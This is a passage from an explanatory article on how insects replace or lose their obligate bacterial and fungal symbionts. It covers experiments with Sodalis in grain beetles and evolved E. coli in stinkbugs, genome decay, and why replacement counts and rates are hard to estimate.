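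These results suggest that the benefit condition is easier to meet than one might expect, at least for a bacterium that starts with a full set of genes. But Koga's team chose the best insects in every generation and transferred the bacteria by hand. In the wild, *E. coli* would have had to get from mother to offspring on its own while it was still a poor partner.

### Winning the gut without helping the host

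*Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* tested whether a strain from the evolution experiment could compete with native symbionts. The researchers fed symbiont-free hatchlings equal mixtures of the evolved *E. coli* and one native *Pantoea* symbiont, then checked which bacterium filled the gut. The evolved strain beat all four native symbionts that can grow outside the insect. In most adults, it also beat the symbiont that every stinkbug on the Japanese mainland carries, which has a reduced genome and cannot grow in culture.

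The evolved strain was nonetheless a worse partner. In their first 30 days as adults, females with the mainland symbiont laid about 300 eggs, those with the other native symbionts about 200, and those with the evolved *E. coli* fewer than 100. Females with the evolved *E. coli* also took more than ten days after becoming adults to start laying, compared with five or six days for those with the mainland symbiont. The researchers call the strain a "cheater", meaning a microbe that benefits from a partnership without contributing its full share.

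The low egg count is unsurprising because the evolution experiment selected for fast growth or green colour, not for egg number. It shows that a bacterium can become good at occupying an insect without becoming equally good at helping it, and Koga and Wang conclude that the two traits can evolve separately.

The researchers also describe the evolved strain as displacing the native symbionts, which slightly overstates the evidence. Both bacteria entered an empty gut at the same time, and the evolved strain outcompeted the native symbionts to colonize it. This may be easier than displacing a symbiont that already occupies the gut. They expect that the evolved strain could do that too, but have not yet tested it.

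The result also differs from similar contests in other stinkbugs. The bean bug *Riptortus pedestris* picks up its symbiont from the soil in each generation, and its native strain consistently beats other bacteria that can live in its gut. To explain the difference, the researchers speculate that bean bugs and their symbionts have had to evolve ways of excluding the many other microbes that a young insect swallows. *Plautia* mothers pass an almost pure culture to their young, so their symbionts may have been under little selection to stay competitive. Symbionts inside an insect's cells are even more isolated, and by the same reasoning might be even less able to compete with a rival.

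The table compares the main experiments against the four conditions.

| Experiment | Newcomer persists | Passes to offspring | Old symbiont disappears | Host benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S. praecaptivus* in the grain beetle | Yes | 93.75% | Yes, in all six third-generation specimens | No |
| *S. praecaptivus* in maize weevils with their native symbiont | Yes | 19% on average | No | Not shown |
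| Modified *S. praecaptivus* in symbiont-free maize weevils | Yes | About 50% for the unmodified strain | Researchers had removed it | Yes, compared with no symbiont |
| Evolved *E. coli* in the stinkbug | Yes | Researchers transferred it during the evolution experiment | Mostly, when both started together | Yes, compared with no symbiont, but less than from the native ones |

No unrelated newcomer has yet met all four conditions in an experiment. The closest case to a complete replacement is still the exchange of one *Buchnera* strain for another in pea aphids.

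### Did the old partner fail, or did the newcomer push it out?

Biologists usually explain replacement by the decay of the old symbiont. Once Muller's ratchet has made it less useful to the host, insects that acquire a better one leave more offspring. On this view, the newcomer becomes useful before the old symbiont disappears. The case of the grain beetle suggests that a newcomer may instead invade and eliminate the old symbiont whether or not the host gains. According to Krüsemer and colleagues, nobody had previously described a new microbe causing such a loss.

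Decay can slow down, which is a difficulty for the decay explanation. *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* compared how fast one gene had changed in symbionts of different ages. The gene changed at a rate of 19–34% per 50 million years in *Riesia*, which has lived in the lice of humans and other primates for 13 to 25 million years, but at only 1–2% in partnerships about 100 million years old. Age accounted for 78% of the variation in rates.

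The researchers attribute the slowdown to selection among hosts. A tight bottleneck makes the bacteria within one insect very similar, but it can increase the differences between the bacteria of different insects. Insects with the most damaged symbionts leave the fewest young, which removes the worst mutations from the population. If each new mutation also does more harm than the last, selection becomes stronger as damage builds up. This would help explain how *Buchnera* has lasted so long, and it means we cannot assume that decay will steadily lead to replacement.

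The pattern could have other causes. Older partnerships might have larger symbiont populations, in which chance has less influence, but the researchers had no population estimates to check this. Errors in dating could also exaggerate the trend. If biologists underestimate a partnership's age, they will overestimate its rate of change, because they calculate the rate by dividing genetic change by time.

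The same pattern could arise if only some partnerships survived. Suppose that symbionts decay at different rates, and that insects replace the fastest-decaying ones within 50 million years. The partnerships that reach 100 million years will then be those with slow decay, even if no symbiont's decay ever slowed. So the data fit both selection limiting the damage and decay leading to replacement.

In the grain beetle, the old symbiont, *Shikimatogenerans*, was still working. Beetles not infected by the newcomer had darker cuticles and lived much longer than infected ones, so the host did not need a new partner. This counts against the idea that a symbiont must be failing before an insect can lose it. But gene loss may still have contributed by leaving *Shikimatogenerans* defenceless, because a symbiont can keep the few genes its host needs and lose those that would help it cope with a rival.

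The maize weevil fits this idea because its native symbiont is a recent arrival with a large genome, and the same *S. praecaptivus* strain did not displace it. But the two insects differ in many other ways, and the strain spread less efficiently in weevils even without a competing symbiont.

A reduced genome does not always make a symbiont a weak competitor. In the stinkbug, *E. coli* with a single disabled gene (one from the glucose system) beat a native symbiont that can still grow in culture. It also led at first against the mainland symbiont, which has a reduced genome, but had lost by the time the insects became adults.

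The invasion explanation is also incomplete, because a bacterium that takes over one insect still has to spread through a population. Suppose an infected mother raises *w* surviving daughters for every one raised by an uninfected mother, and a fraction *t* of her daughters inherit the newcomer. If the newcomer passes only through mothers, it becomes more common only when *w* × *t* is greater than 1.

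At the grain beetle's transmission rate of 93.75%, *w* would have to exceed about 1.07, so infected mothers would need to raise at least 7% more daughters than uninfected ones. Instead, they had fewer young and died sooner. At 50% transmission, as in the symbiont-free weevils, infected mothers would need to raise more than twice as many daughters. For the evolved *E. coli* in a population with the mainland symbiont, *w* would also be too low, at about a quarter, because its hosts laid at most a third as many eggs as those with the mainland symbiont and fewer of their hatchlings would reach adulthood.

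A harmful newcomer could still spread if it passed between unrelated insects, which may be easier for a gut bacterium than for one in the ovaries, or if it manipulated its host's reproduction, as *Wolbachia* does. It could also spread if a few infected females founded an isolated population with no uninfected competitors. Without something like this, invasion explains how an individual insect loses its old symbiont, but not how a whole species does.

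Decay of the old symbiont could allow a newcomer to spread. If mothers with a healthy old symbiont raise 100 daughters each and mothers with only the newcomer raise 60, the newcomer cannot spread. But if the old symbiont decays until its hosts raise only 50, *w* becomes 60/50, or 1.2. With the grain beetle's transmission rate, *w* × *t* is then about 1.13, and the newcomer spreads. The insects gain by changing symbionts, but they still raise fewer daughters than their ancestors did before the old symbiont began to decay.

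## Is the insect less dependent after the change?

After a fungus replaces *Hodgkinia* in a cicada, the cicada needs the fungus instead. It still needs histidine and methionine, because xylem sap lacks them. Whether a change makes an insect less dependent therefore varies with the kind of change and the kind of dependence.

| Change | Need for the old partner | Need for the function | Need for a new partner |
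|---|---|---|---|
| A helper joins the old symbiont | Continues | Continues | Begins |
| A newcomer replaces the only symbiont | Ends | Continues | Begins |
| A newcomer replaces one of two co-obligate symbionts | Ends for one, continues for the other | Continues | Begins |
| The insect loses its symbiont after a change of diet | Ends | Continues, but food meets it | None |
| The insect loses its symbiont after acquiring the genes | Ends | Continues, but the insect meets it | None |

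Only the last two changes leave the insect without a microbe it has to keep alive.

### Back into the rabbit hole

In the "rabbit hole" argument, Bennett and Moran describe three forces that bind a host and its symbiont more tightly over time: genetic drift in the symbiont, the host's compensation for the damage, and competition among the symbiont cells inside one insect. A mutant cell that divides faster can reach more of the insect's eggs, even if it supplies the host with less and so leaves the mother with fewer young. Selection among insects limits this, because families in which the mutant has taken over leave fewer descendants. But new mutants keep arising, and hosts have to keep evolving ways to contain them.

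All three forces also act on a new symbiont if it passes only from mother to offspring. Bennett and Moran therefore argue that replacement can slow the descent into the rabbit hole, but that the new symbiont will eventually suffer the same severe gene loss.

The genome of a replacement symbiont can shrink greatly, as in *Serratia symbiotica*, a bacterium that has become a helper in several aphid lineages. Gil and Latorre compare its strains with a free-living relative whose genome has 5.11 million DNA letters. A strain that black bean aphids can live without has 3.58 million, and the co-obligate strain in *Tuberolachnus salignus* has 0.65 million. The number of coding genes falls from 3,398 to 495 across the series. These are separate living strains, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly any one genome decayed. *Burkholderia* bacteria in some scale insects have also become obligate symbionts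 with eroded genomes, according to *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects*.

Hosts also adapt to new symbionts. In one tribe of spittlebugs, a relative of *Sodalis* replaced *Zinderia*, and it lives in a different type of cell from the one that houses *Zinderia* in other spittlebugs. Bennett and Moran think it first lived alongside *Zinderia* by invading separate cells. They report that new symbionts usually live in new cell types in cicadas, spittlebugs, leafhoppers and planthoppers.

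A new symbiont may also leave the insect dependent on two partners instead of one, because each symbiont can lose genes that the other still has. Suppose both can initially make the same eight nutrients, and each is equally likely to be the first to lose any one of these abilities. The chance that the old symbiont is the first to lose each of the eight is then 1 in 256 (½⁸). If it had a 90% chance of losing each ability first, that chance would be about 43% (0.9⁸). Real losses are not independent, but the example shows why each symbiont is likely to end up supplying some of the nutrients unless the old one is losing genes much faster.

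*Symbiont replacements reset the co-evolutionary relationship between insects and their heritable bacteria* compares two leafhoppers to examine what a replacement does to the host's own genome. The aster leafhopper still has the ancestral pair of symbionts, *Sulcia* (190,000 DNA letters) and *Nasuia* (112,000). The glassy-winged sharpshooter has *Sulcia* (245,000) and *Baumannia* (686,000), which replaced *Nasuia*. Together, the sharpshooter's symbionts have about three times as much DNA as the aster leafhopper's.

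The sharpshooter and the aster leafhopper both support their symbionts with genes acquired from other organisms, duplicated genes of their own, and genes that originally served their mitochondria. The sharpshooter has fewer of these support systems for essential bacterial processes. It lacks some of the genes the aster leafhopper needs to sustain *Nasuia* and its smaller *Sulcia*, and it gives *Baumannia* only limited help. A more capable symbiont therefore seems to need less from its host.

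This reduces the host's burden, but not its need for the nutrients. The comparison involves only two species, so it can't establish whether the sharpshooter lost support genes after the replacement or the aster leafhopper gained extra ones as its own symbionts decayed. If the sharpshooter lost them, it would find it harder to take *Nasuia* back.

The insect may even need more from its symbionts than before, because a more capable partner can let it live on a new food that it couldn't survive on alone. Bennett and Moran suggest that *Baumannia*, which can make many more nutrients than *Nasuia*, helped sharpshooters move from phloem sap to the poorer xylem sap. Sharpshooters that feed on xylem now need those extra nutrients. Grain weevils may have become more dependent in a similar way when they moved to a food that lacks the vitamins *Sodalis* supplies.

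### Would a fungus decay more slowly?

The rabbit-hole argument is based mainly on bacteria, and a fungus starts with far more genes than a bacterium. The fungi sequenced from one cicada and one aphid each have a genome roughly 40 times the size of that of the *Buchnera* in pea aphids. These fungi can lose many genes before they fail to make an amino acid. A fungus that reproduces sexually can also recombine its genes.

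Fungi may also provide more nutrients than the bacteria they replace. *Friendly fungi* (Siehl, Vyhnal and Goffredi, 2024) describes fungal symbionts of cicadas and planthoppers as sources of vitamins, amino acids and sterols (fatty compounds that sap-feeding insects cannot get from their diet). The fungi make the amino acids by recycling uric acid, a waste product that contains nitrogen.

Recombination seems to protect some inherited symbionts, such as those of the deep-sea clam. The bacterium *Verminephrobacter* has lived in earthworms for a very long time, and offspring can inherit it from either parent. Bennett and Moran report that it still takes up foreign DNA and has not undergone genome reduction.

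It is unclear whether fungal symbionts still recombine. The aphid fungus has kept its genes for sexual reproduction, but Siehl and colleagues report that *Ophiocordyceps* fungi living in the fat body appear to reproduce only asexually, by budding. They suggest that the lack of sexual reproduction helps the insect survive by limiting the growth of large, harmful fruiting structures. If so, fungi that are safe for an insect to house may also have lost recombination.

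The two genomes are not enough to establish how fast fungal genomes decay, especially as the cicada fungus probably arrived recently. Siehl and colleagues estimate that such fungi entered insects about 40 to 150 million years ago. Comparing fungi that entered their hosts at different, well-dated times would be a better test, especially if the comparison included lineages never seen to reproduce sexually.

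The genomes of old symbionts do not always keep decaying quickly either. They can become extremely small and then change little for a very long time. *Alternative Transmission Patterns in Independently Acquired Nutritional Cosymbionts of Dictyopharidae Planthoppers* compares *Sulcia* in planthoppers whose lineages separated about 200 million years ago. The *Sulcia* genome has 156,000 letters in one planthopper and 142,000 to 148,000 in the others, with essentially the same genes for making nutrients.

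Mitochondria, the energy-producing structures in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria. Bennett and Moran think they escaped genetic decay mainly because the genes that control their replication moved into the host's genome. In animals, selection in the female germ line also removes mitochondria with harmful mutations before they can spread. Stopping the decay did not make the host less dependent, since animals still cannot live without mitochondria.

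### The partners that stay

When a cicada replaces *Hodgkinia*, it usually keeps *Sulcia*. In the survey by Matsuura and colleagues, all the Japanese cicadas with fungal symbionts still had *Sulcia*. These cicadas replaced the partner that supplied less, and they still depend on *Sulcia* for eight of the ten essential amino acids.

However, the sequenced cicada fungus has the genes to make all the amino acids, including those eight. Some cicadas might therefore be able to live without *Sulcia*, although its presence in every species suggests otherwise. The fungus may not make enough of each amino acid, or *Sulcia* may make them more efficiently. Removing *Sulcia* from a cicada that has a fungus would test this, but the experiment would be difficult because cicadas spend years underground. If both symbionts can supply the eight amino acids now, later gene losses in the fungus could make *Sulcia*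 indispensable again.

Planthoppers usually carry two ancient bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, but some have replaced both with a fungus. Siehl and colleagues collected 42 species of planthoppers and related insects in a Costa Rican rainforest and searched them for bacterial and fungal DNA. Fifteen planthopper species had an *Ophiocordyceps* fungus and none of the known bacterial symbionts. Two others, from the family Issidae, had the fungus and both bacteria.

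The search could have missed some bacteria. The team did not find *Sulcia* in two large planthoppers of another family, perhaps because the dissected samples left out the tissue where it lives. But the same mistake is unlikely to have occurred in 15 species that all happened to have a fungus. The planthoppers with the fungus no longer need either old bacterium, but they appear to need the fungus for everything the two bacteria supplied. They now have one essential partner to maintain instead of two, but no second supplier.

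Adelgids, aphid relatives that feed on conifer sap, have replaced both members of their pair of bacterial symbionts, one at a time. *Dynamic Acquisition and Loss of Dual-Obligate Symbionts in the Plant-Sap-Feeding Adelgidae* proposes that in one lineage a *Serratia*-type bacterium first replaced the original symbiont, and *Vallotia* later joined it. In the ancestor of the adelgids that use larch, the *Serratia*-type bacterium then disappeared, and another bacterium, *Profftia*, joined *Vallotia*.

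*Transitional genomes and nutritional role reversals identified for dual symbionts of adelgids* describes this history as unusual, because most sap-feeding insects have kept their oldest symbiont. It also reports that adelgid symbionts vary in how they divide nutritional roles, whereas in other insects the older symbiont fills most of them. This variation may have made the older adelgid symbionts easier to replace. The larch adelgids have replaced all the symbionts their distant ancestors had, but they still have two.

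### Living without a symbiont

An insect becomes independent of symbionts only if it loses them without replacing them. This can happen when a new diet supplies what the symbiont used to make. The best-documented case among the insects described so far is the weevil *Sitophilus linearis*, which develops in legume pods and has no bacteria in its cells. Most of its close relatives have symbionts, so its ancestors very probably had one and lost it.

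The evidence that *S. linearis* lost its symbiont is stronger than the evidence for why it did. Legumes could have made the symbiont unnecessary, or the weevil could have lost it for another reason and survived only because it already lived on legumes. Researchers could rear the weevil on cereal grain and on legumes, then compare its growth and cuticle. If it did much worse on cereal, and adding the missing nutrients removed the difference, that would show that legumes now provide what the symbiont once did.

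Bennett and Moran suggest that a whole subfamily of leafhoppers, the Typhlocybinae, also lost its symbionts when it switched from phloem sap to parenchyma, the soft living tissue of leaves. Leafhoppers descend from insects that had *Sulcia*, so a group without it must have lost it. But the match between the diet and the loss does not establish whether the switch in diet or the loss came first.

Either change would make the insect depend on a particular diet instead of a microbe. An insect can also come to depend on its diet while keeping the symbiont, as in gall-feeding aphids whose *Buchnera* no longer make certain nutrients. Bennett and Moran warn that a narrower diet can reduce the population and may eventually lead to extinction if suitable plants become rare.

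Reed beetles show why a change of diet often ends only part of an insect's dependence on its symbiont. Their larvae drink plant sap and seem to rely on a symbiont for most essential amino acids and riboflavin. The adults eat leaves, and the same symbiont can help them break down pectin, a component of plant cell walls. *Bacterial symbionts support larval sap feeding and adult folivory* examines symbiont genomes from 26 species. In several lineages that switched to plants with little pectin, the symbiont independently lost its genes for pectinases, the enzymes that digest pectin.

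These adults had less use for pectinases, but their larvae still needed amino acids, so the beetles kept the symbiont. The beetles also probably became less able to return to plants rich in pectin. A reed beetle could live without the symbiont only if its diet met its needs as both a larva and an adult.

A richer diet would not be enough to free an aphid either, because its development has also come to depend on *Buchnera*. A change of diet is more likely to free an insect whose dependence is still mainly nutritional, such as a cereal weevil.

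The second route is for the insect to acquire the missing ability itself. It can do this through horizontal gene transfer, in which a gene passes from one species into the genome of another. Leaf beetles are the best-studied example. They have acquired many microbial genes for enzymes that digest plant cell walls, though some species rely on symbionts for such enzymes.

Roy Kirsch's team compared the genomes and active genes of 74 leaf beetle species from every subfamily, according to the Max Planck Society's *Symbioses and gene transfer in leaf beetles*. They recorded whether each enzyme came from the beetle or a symbiont, then used the beetles' family tree to infer when the enzymes were gained and lost. The data record *Symbiosis and horizontal gene transfer shaped the evolution of herbivory* reports multiple gene transfers from microbes to beetles and at least three separate acquisitions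 of nutritional symbionts.

Leaf beetles provide good evidence that insects gain these abilities through gene transfer, but the final step to independence, losing the symbiont, is still a proposal. On the website of Jena's Beutenberg Campus, Martin Kaltenpoth explains that a beetle's own pectinase gene becomes unnecessary once a symbiont supplies the enzyme, and the beetle can then lose the gene. Later, the symbiont's gene may move into the beetle's genome, and the symbiont may disappear. He says that this process needs more study.

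Independence can also be temporary. A beetle lineage with its own pectinase can acquire a symbiont that makes the same enzyme, lose its own gene, and become dependent again. Dependence need not be a disadvantage. *Paleocene origin of a streamlined digestive symbiosis in leaf beetles* (2024) reports that beetle lineages with the digestive symbiont *Stammera* feed on more kinds of plants and have more species than relatives without symbionts.

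An insect can probably replace a symbiont with its own genes most easily when one or a few enzymes can do the whole job. *Metabolic Coevolution in the Bacterial Symbiosis of Whiteflies* identifies many whitefly genes that compensate for damaged or missing amino acid genes in the symbiont *Portiera*. But whiteflies still have *Portiera*, and to live without it they would also have to take over everything else it does for them.

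### Why the symbiont cannot leave

An insect can sometimes replace its symbiont, but a symbiont with a reduced genome has almost no way to switch hosts, because it relies on what its host provides and passes only from mother to egg. Gil and Latorre note that most obligate symbionts of insects cannot grow in culture outside their hosts. According to *Extended genomes*, continued genome decay can remove the ability to switch hosts altogether.

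Moran and Yun moved *Buchnera* from one pea aphid line to another by injection, so the bacterium did not have to survive the transfer unaided.

A symbiont can lose the ability to live outside its host while its genome is still large. *Sodalis pierantonius* can no longer thrive outside the weevil's cells, even though its partnership with the weevil is recent. The *Serratia* strain from black bean aphids has a smaller genome but can still grow in culture. Which genes a symbiont has lost therefore matters more than its genome size. Fungal symbionts may lose this ability too, since most of the cicada fungi that Matsuura and colleagues tried to culture did not grow.

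When an insect replaces its symbiont, the old symbiont's lineage in that host dies out. *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont* therefore describes extreme genome reduction as an evolutionary dead end, in which the symbiont population collapses or another microbe replaces it. But this can take a very long time, as the nearly unchanged *Sulcia* of planthoppers shows. The loss is also specific to each host lineage, so *Hodgkinia* has disappeared from many cicadas but survives in others, where it is just as unable to leave its host.

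Krüsemer and colleagues saw grain beetles infected with *Sodalis praecaptivus* lose their old symbiont, *Shikimatogenerans*, within three generations. They analysed the activity of 276 protein-coding genes in *Shikimatogenerans*, while *Sodalis* has more than 4,600 genes. The beetles that lost *Shikimatogenerans* also had no visible bacteriomes. These organs had either not developed or had shrunk until the team could no longer find them. If a beetle does not form bacteriomes without *Shikimatogenerans*, the symbiont could not easily return even if someone injected it.

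Some of a lost symbiont's genes can survive in its successors. This probably happened with the vitamin genes now found in the *Erwinia* symbionts of some aphids.

A symbiont that cannot leave its host depends on the host's survival, but it may not benefit the host. In Lynch and colleagues' theory, exploitation is more likely when a host cell contains many symbionts, when selection acts more strongly on the symbionts than on the host, or when the symbionts can pass between unrelated hosts. A newcomer that can still pass between unrelated insects may therefore be more capable than the old symbiont but more likely to exploit its host. Losing this ability would remove one reason for exploitation, but symbionts inside the insect would still compete. It also would not make the newcomer useful straight away, as the harm that *S. praecaptivus* did to grain beetles shows.

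## How often do replacements happen, and which failures do we not see?

Besides cicadas, aphids and weevils, the table covers six other insect groups that have replaced a symbiont. It leaves out cases in which a newcomer joined the old symbiont without replacing it.

| Insects | Old partner | New partner | Replacements | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spittlebugs | *Zinderia* | A relative of *Sodalis* | At least 1 | Good: one tribe has the newcomer where other spittlebugs have *Zinderia* |
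| Mealybugs | Bacteria that share the work with *Tremblaya* | Other bacteria | Several, number unclear | Moderate: reviews agree that it happened but give no count |
| Adelgids | *Annandia*, then a relative of *Serratia* | The *Serratia* relative, then *Vallotia* | 2 | Moderate: inferred mainly from which bacteria each branch has today |
| Leafhoppers | *Nasuia*, and sometimes *Sulcia* too | *Baumannia*, *Sodalis*, *Arsenophonus* or a fungus | About 5 | Good for *Baumannia*, weaker for the others |
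| Feather lice | Mostly unknown | *Sodalis* | Many, no firm count | Strong for repeated acquisition, weak for the number |
| Louse flies | *Arsenophonus* or *Sodalis* | Other strains of *Arsenophonus*, perhaps also *Sodalis* | Several, one of them recent | Moderate: the flies' own family tree is uncertain |

The adelgid count comes from *Dynamic Acquisition and Loss of Dual-Obligate Symbionts in the Plant-Sap-Feeding Adelgidae*, which also infers five separate gains of a second symbiont. The paper treats *Annandia* as the original partner because two early branches of the adelgid tree still share it. Most of the bacterial trees were too uncertain to compare closely with the insects' tree.

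Some leafhoppers may be at an intermediate stage of symbiont replacement, which is rarely seen. Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues (2016), in *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae*, examined three species and found *Ophiocordyceps* fungi in the fat body of each. *Ledropsis discolor* also had *Sulcia*, but the team detected no bacterial symbiont in the other two. None had *Nasuia*, the usual second partner of leafhoppers. The team proposed that a fungus replaced first *Nasuia* and then *Sulcia*.

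The team could not establish how these three of the roughly 300 eared leafhopper species are related. The two species without *Sulcia* may therefore reflect one loss or two, and the three fungi may have arrived separately. The total of about five for all leafhoppers assumes that the fungi arrived once. It also counts *Baumannia* in sharpshooters and three other leafhopper species in which Nishino and colleagues list a different partner in place of *Nasuia*.

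### Why the lice have no firm count

Feathers lack vitamins that lice need, and many feather lice get them from bacteria. Soto-Patiño, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and repeated acquisition of Sodalis endosymbiotic bacteria*, searched DNA from 1,020 feather lice and found *Sodalis* in 228 of them, representing 57 of the 140 genera sampled. Closely related lice often have distantly related *Sodalis*. Lice inherit *Sodalis* through the egg, so the evolutionary trees of lice and bacteria would match if lice had acquired it only once, early on.

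The *Sodalis* tree also has many long branches radiating from almost the same point. Free-living bacteria change slowly, so symbionts that insects acquire at different times start with nearly the same genome. Each captured lineage then evolves quickly and independently. The free-living *Sodalis praecaptivus* has a very short branch close to most of the lice's symbionts, as this explanation predicts.

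To compare the two trees, the team used software that assigns a penalty to each kind of event and finds the history with the lowest total penalty. When the penalty for a transfer between lice was 2, that history had 154 transfers and nine losses. Lice on different bird species seldom meet, so the team raised the transfer penalty to 15. The history with the lowest total penalty then had 11 transfers and 1,113 losses.

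Neither result is a count of replacements. The software has no category for picking up bacteria from the environment, which the team thinks usually happened. Some lice may also have acquired *Sodalis* when they had no other symbiont. Each new symbiont removes the evidence of the previous one, so a lineage that has changed symbionts five times may look as if it has done so once.

Replacements are also hard to count in louse flies, which suck the blood of birds and mammals. Šochová, Husník and colleagues (2017), in *Arsenophonus and Sodalis replacements shape evolution of symbiosis in louse flies*, identified at least four lineages of *Arsenophonus* that are probably obligate, and one of *Sodalis*. In the genus *Crataerina*, a second *Arsenophonus*, whose genome is still shrinking, recently replaced the first. It is unclear how many of the other lineages are replacements because the original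 symbiont of louse flies could have been either *Arsenophonus* or *Sodalis*.

### Lasting partnerships, and why a count is not a rate

Many partnerships have lasted much longer. *Sulcia* has survived for about 260 million years in most of the insects that inherited it, and biologists know of only two replacements of *Buchnera* among some 5,000 aphid species. *Symbionts in waiting* (Morrow, Hall and Riegler, 2017) found the ancient symbiont *Carsonella* in all 25 psyllid species it examined, but the second symbiont differed even between closely related psyllids.

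*Dynamic Acquisition and Loss* cites an estimate of about seven acquisitions or replacements of second symbionts in 260 million years across cicadas, spittlebugs, leafhoppers and planthoppers. That figure is too low, since later work found at least seven losses of *Hodgkinia* in cicadas alone. Dividing 260 million years by seven gives 37 million years, but this is not the typical time between partner changes in a single lineage, because thousands of lineages existed side by side for much of that period and each could have changed partners.

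The replacement rate is the number of replacements divided by the total time over which all the lineages could have had one. Take the four invented cicadas from earlier, whose lines split 20, 8 and 6 million years ago. The ancestral line of A and B lasted 12 million years before it split, and that of C and D lasted 14 million. Together with the branches leading to the four species, this gives 8 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 12 + 14 = 54 million years.

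If these cicadas replaced symbionts four times, the rate is one replacement per 13.5 million years of lineage history. Dividing the group's 20-million-year age by four would give one per 5 million years, which is far too frequent because it treats four lineages as one.

None of the sources on these insects gives both a count of replacements and a total branch length, so we can't report a proper rate. For adelgids, we can set limits on the total branch length. The group has about 70 species and is roughly 90 million years old. If nearly all the species separated recently, the tree is little more than two branches of 90 million years each, or about 180 million years in total. If they all separated at the start, the total is 70 × 90 million, or 6,300 million years.

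Two replacements of the older symbiont could therefore mean anywhere from one per 90 million years of lineage history to one per 3,150 million. Adding up the branch lengths in the adelgid study's dated family tree would narrow this range, but the result would still cover only sampled species and detected replacements.

The replacement rate in one group may also be a poor guide to the rate in another. Aphids and adelgids are close relatives, and each group has two known replacements of its oldest symbiont, although aphids have about 70 times as many species. *Dynamic Acquisition and Loss* suggests that the adelgids' complicated life cycle explains their frequent symbiont changes. Generations on spruce feed on nutrient-rich parenchyma, while generations on a second conifer drink nutrient-poor phloem sap. A failing symbiont would do less harm in the spruce generations, so selection to preserve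 it would be weaker.

### The lineages that are missing

Even a perfect count of replacements in living insects would omit the lineages that died out because they never got a new partner. Suppose the symbionts of 1,000 insect lineages lose a function their hosts need. Twenty find a new partner in time, and the other 980 die out. A biologist studying the survivors will find 20 successful replacements and no failures, although the true success rate was 2%.

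We can't infer the number of attempted replacements from the number of successes. If 20 lineages survive today, they could be what remains of 25, which would be an 80% success rate, or of many more, which would be a much lower rate. The living species would look the same in either case.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 insect lineages, symbionts fail in 1,000, and only 20 of those lineages survive, by acquiring new symbionts. A biologist would see 9,020 living lineages, of which 20, or about 0.2%, had changed partners. Because the 980 extinct lineages are missing from that count, the biologist could easily conclude, wrongly, that symbionts hardly ever fail and that hosts recover when they do.

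The replacements in living insects are good evidence that a host can change an obligate partner, but this bias makes them poor evidence of a host's chances of survival once its partner fails. Those chances could be high if most replacements begin while the old symbiont still works, as in the grain beetle experiment. But replacements that begin this way can also fail unseen, because a harmful new symbiont can wipe out both the old one and the host.

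Some lineages also survive the loss of their symbionts without acquiring new ones. Phylloxerans, the closest relatives of aphids and adelgids, seem to have lost their symbionts entirely while feeding on rich plant tissue inside galls. Biologists can detect both this outcome and replacement by studying living species, but they can't detect extinction this way.

None of the studies described here identifies an insect lineage that died out because its symbiont failed, but evidence from individual insects suggests that this could happen. Aphids without *Buchnera* produce few or no young, and rice weevils without *Sodalis* die on a diet of starch. If a whole wild population lost its symbiont and had no other source of the nutrients it provided, the population would probably die out.

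An extinction caused by a failing symbiont would be hard to recognise afterwards. A fossil may preserve an insect's shape but is unlikely to show whether bacteria in its cells could still make histidine. An inherited symbiont usually disappears along with its host, so there may be no living bacterium left to sequence. Even when we know that a species has vanished, the cause could have been a change in climate, food plants or enemies instead.

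A failing symbiont could also contribute to extinction without being the sole cause. An insect species whose symbiont leaves it growing slowly or tolerating heat badly may survive until a hot summer or a new competitor arrives. Biologists would then blame the summer or the competitor, unless they had already measured the symbiont's condition.

One indirect test is whether groups with badly decayed symbionts have fewer species than their relatives. Adelgids have changed partners often and have only about 70 species, as we would expect if many other adelgid lineages had lost a partner and died out. But all adelgids feed on conifers of the pine family, while aphids use many plant families, which could also explain why adelgids have fewer species. A useful test would need many pairs of related groups with similar diets. Even then, a low number of species could mean that few formed rather than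 that many died out.

A more direct approach would be to follow living populations whose symbionts are already in poor condition and measure how many young fail to inherit a needed symbiont and whether those young survive. Campbell's team looked for missing *Hodgkinia* lineages in cicada eggs and found none, but such losses may be more common in a population close to collapse. Preserved insects from recently vanished populations might also contain enough DNA to show which symbiont genes remained.

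### Where new partners come from

A host's survival after its symbiont fails depends partly on whether a suitable replacement microbe is available. The invented success rate of 2% would result if such a microbe entered each lineage once every million years on average and a lineage could survive 20,000 years with a failing symbiont. A host that already carries a suitable microbe does not have to wait for one.

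Morrow and colleagues call such microbes "symbionts in waiting". They sequenced a bacterial marker gene from 191 psyllids and found that most species had one main symbiont besides *Carsonella*. But five species had two or three, and the team thinks these species may be undergoing a replacement or a new division of labour.

In the gall-forming psyllid *Schedotrioza serrata*, every insect tested had both *Arsenophonus* and *Sodalis*. The two bacteria may be competing, or they may have shared the work for a long time. The marker gene can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't show what each bacterium makes. Comparing their whole genomes and locating each bacterium within the insect would help.

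Some apparent candidates for replacing a symbiont may not be present in the insect at all. Researchers found traces of *Arsenophonus* in every *Protyora sterculiae* psyllid they tested, but a separate search of the species' whole DNA did not detect it. That search did confirm the insect's two more abundant symbionts, so the evidence for them is stronger.

A microbe can reach a new host when related insects interbreed, or through parasites, predators and shared food. *Rickettsia* bacteria can pass between whiteflies through plant sap. It is less clear that psyllids exchange symbionts this way, because an earlier search of eucalyptus leaves found none of the symbionts of the *Cardiaspina* psyllids that feed on them. Morrow and colleagues warn that insects may lose many, perhaps most, of the microbes they acquire. The host can survive such a loss if its old symbiont still works, and a later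 survey would find no trace of the lost microbe.

The present obligate symbiont of the sheep ked *Melophagus ovinus*, a louse fly, is an *Arsenophonus*, but some keds also carry *Sodalis melophagi*. Šochová and colleagues report that this *Sodalis* has genes for making all the B vitamins that *Arsenophonus* can make, as well as thiamine. It also lives in the mother's milk glands, from which it can pass to her young. It therefore seems to have the abilities and means of inheritance it would need to replace *Arsenophonus*.

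*Sodalis* also has many relatives living outside insects. Researchers first isolated *S. praecaptivus* from a hand wound caused by a tree branch, and another free-living species was found in rotting wood. Insects, including the ancestors of grain weevils, some spittlebugs and many feather lice, have repeatedly acquired members of this genus. If one of these symbionts loses genes, its free-living relatives may still have the full set.

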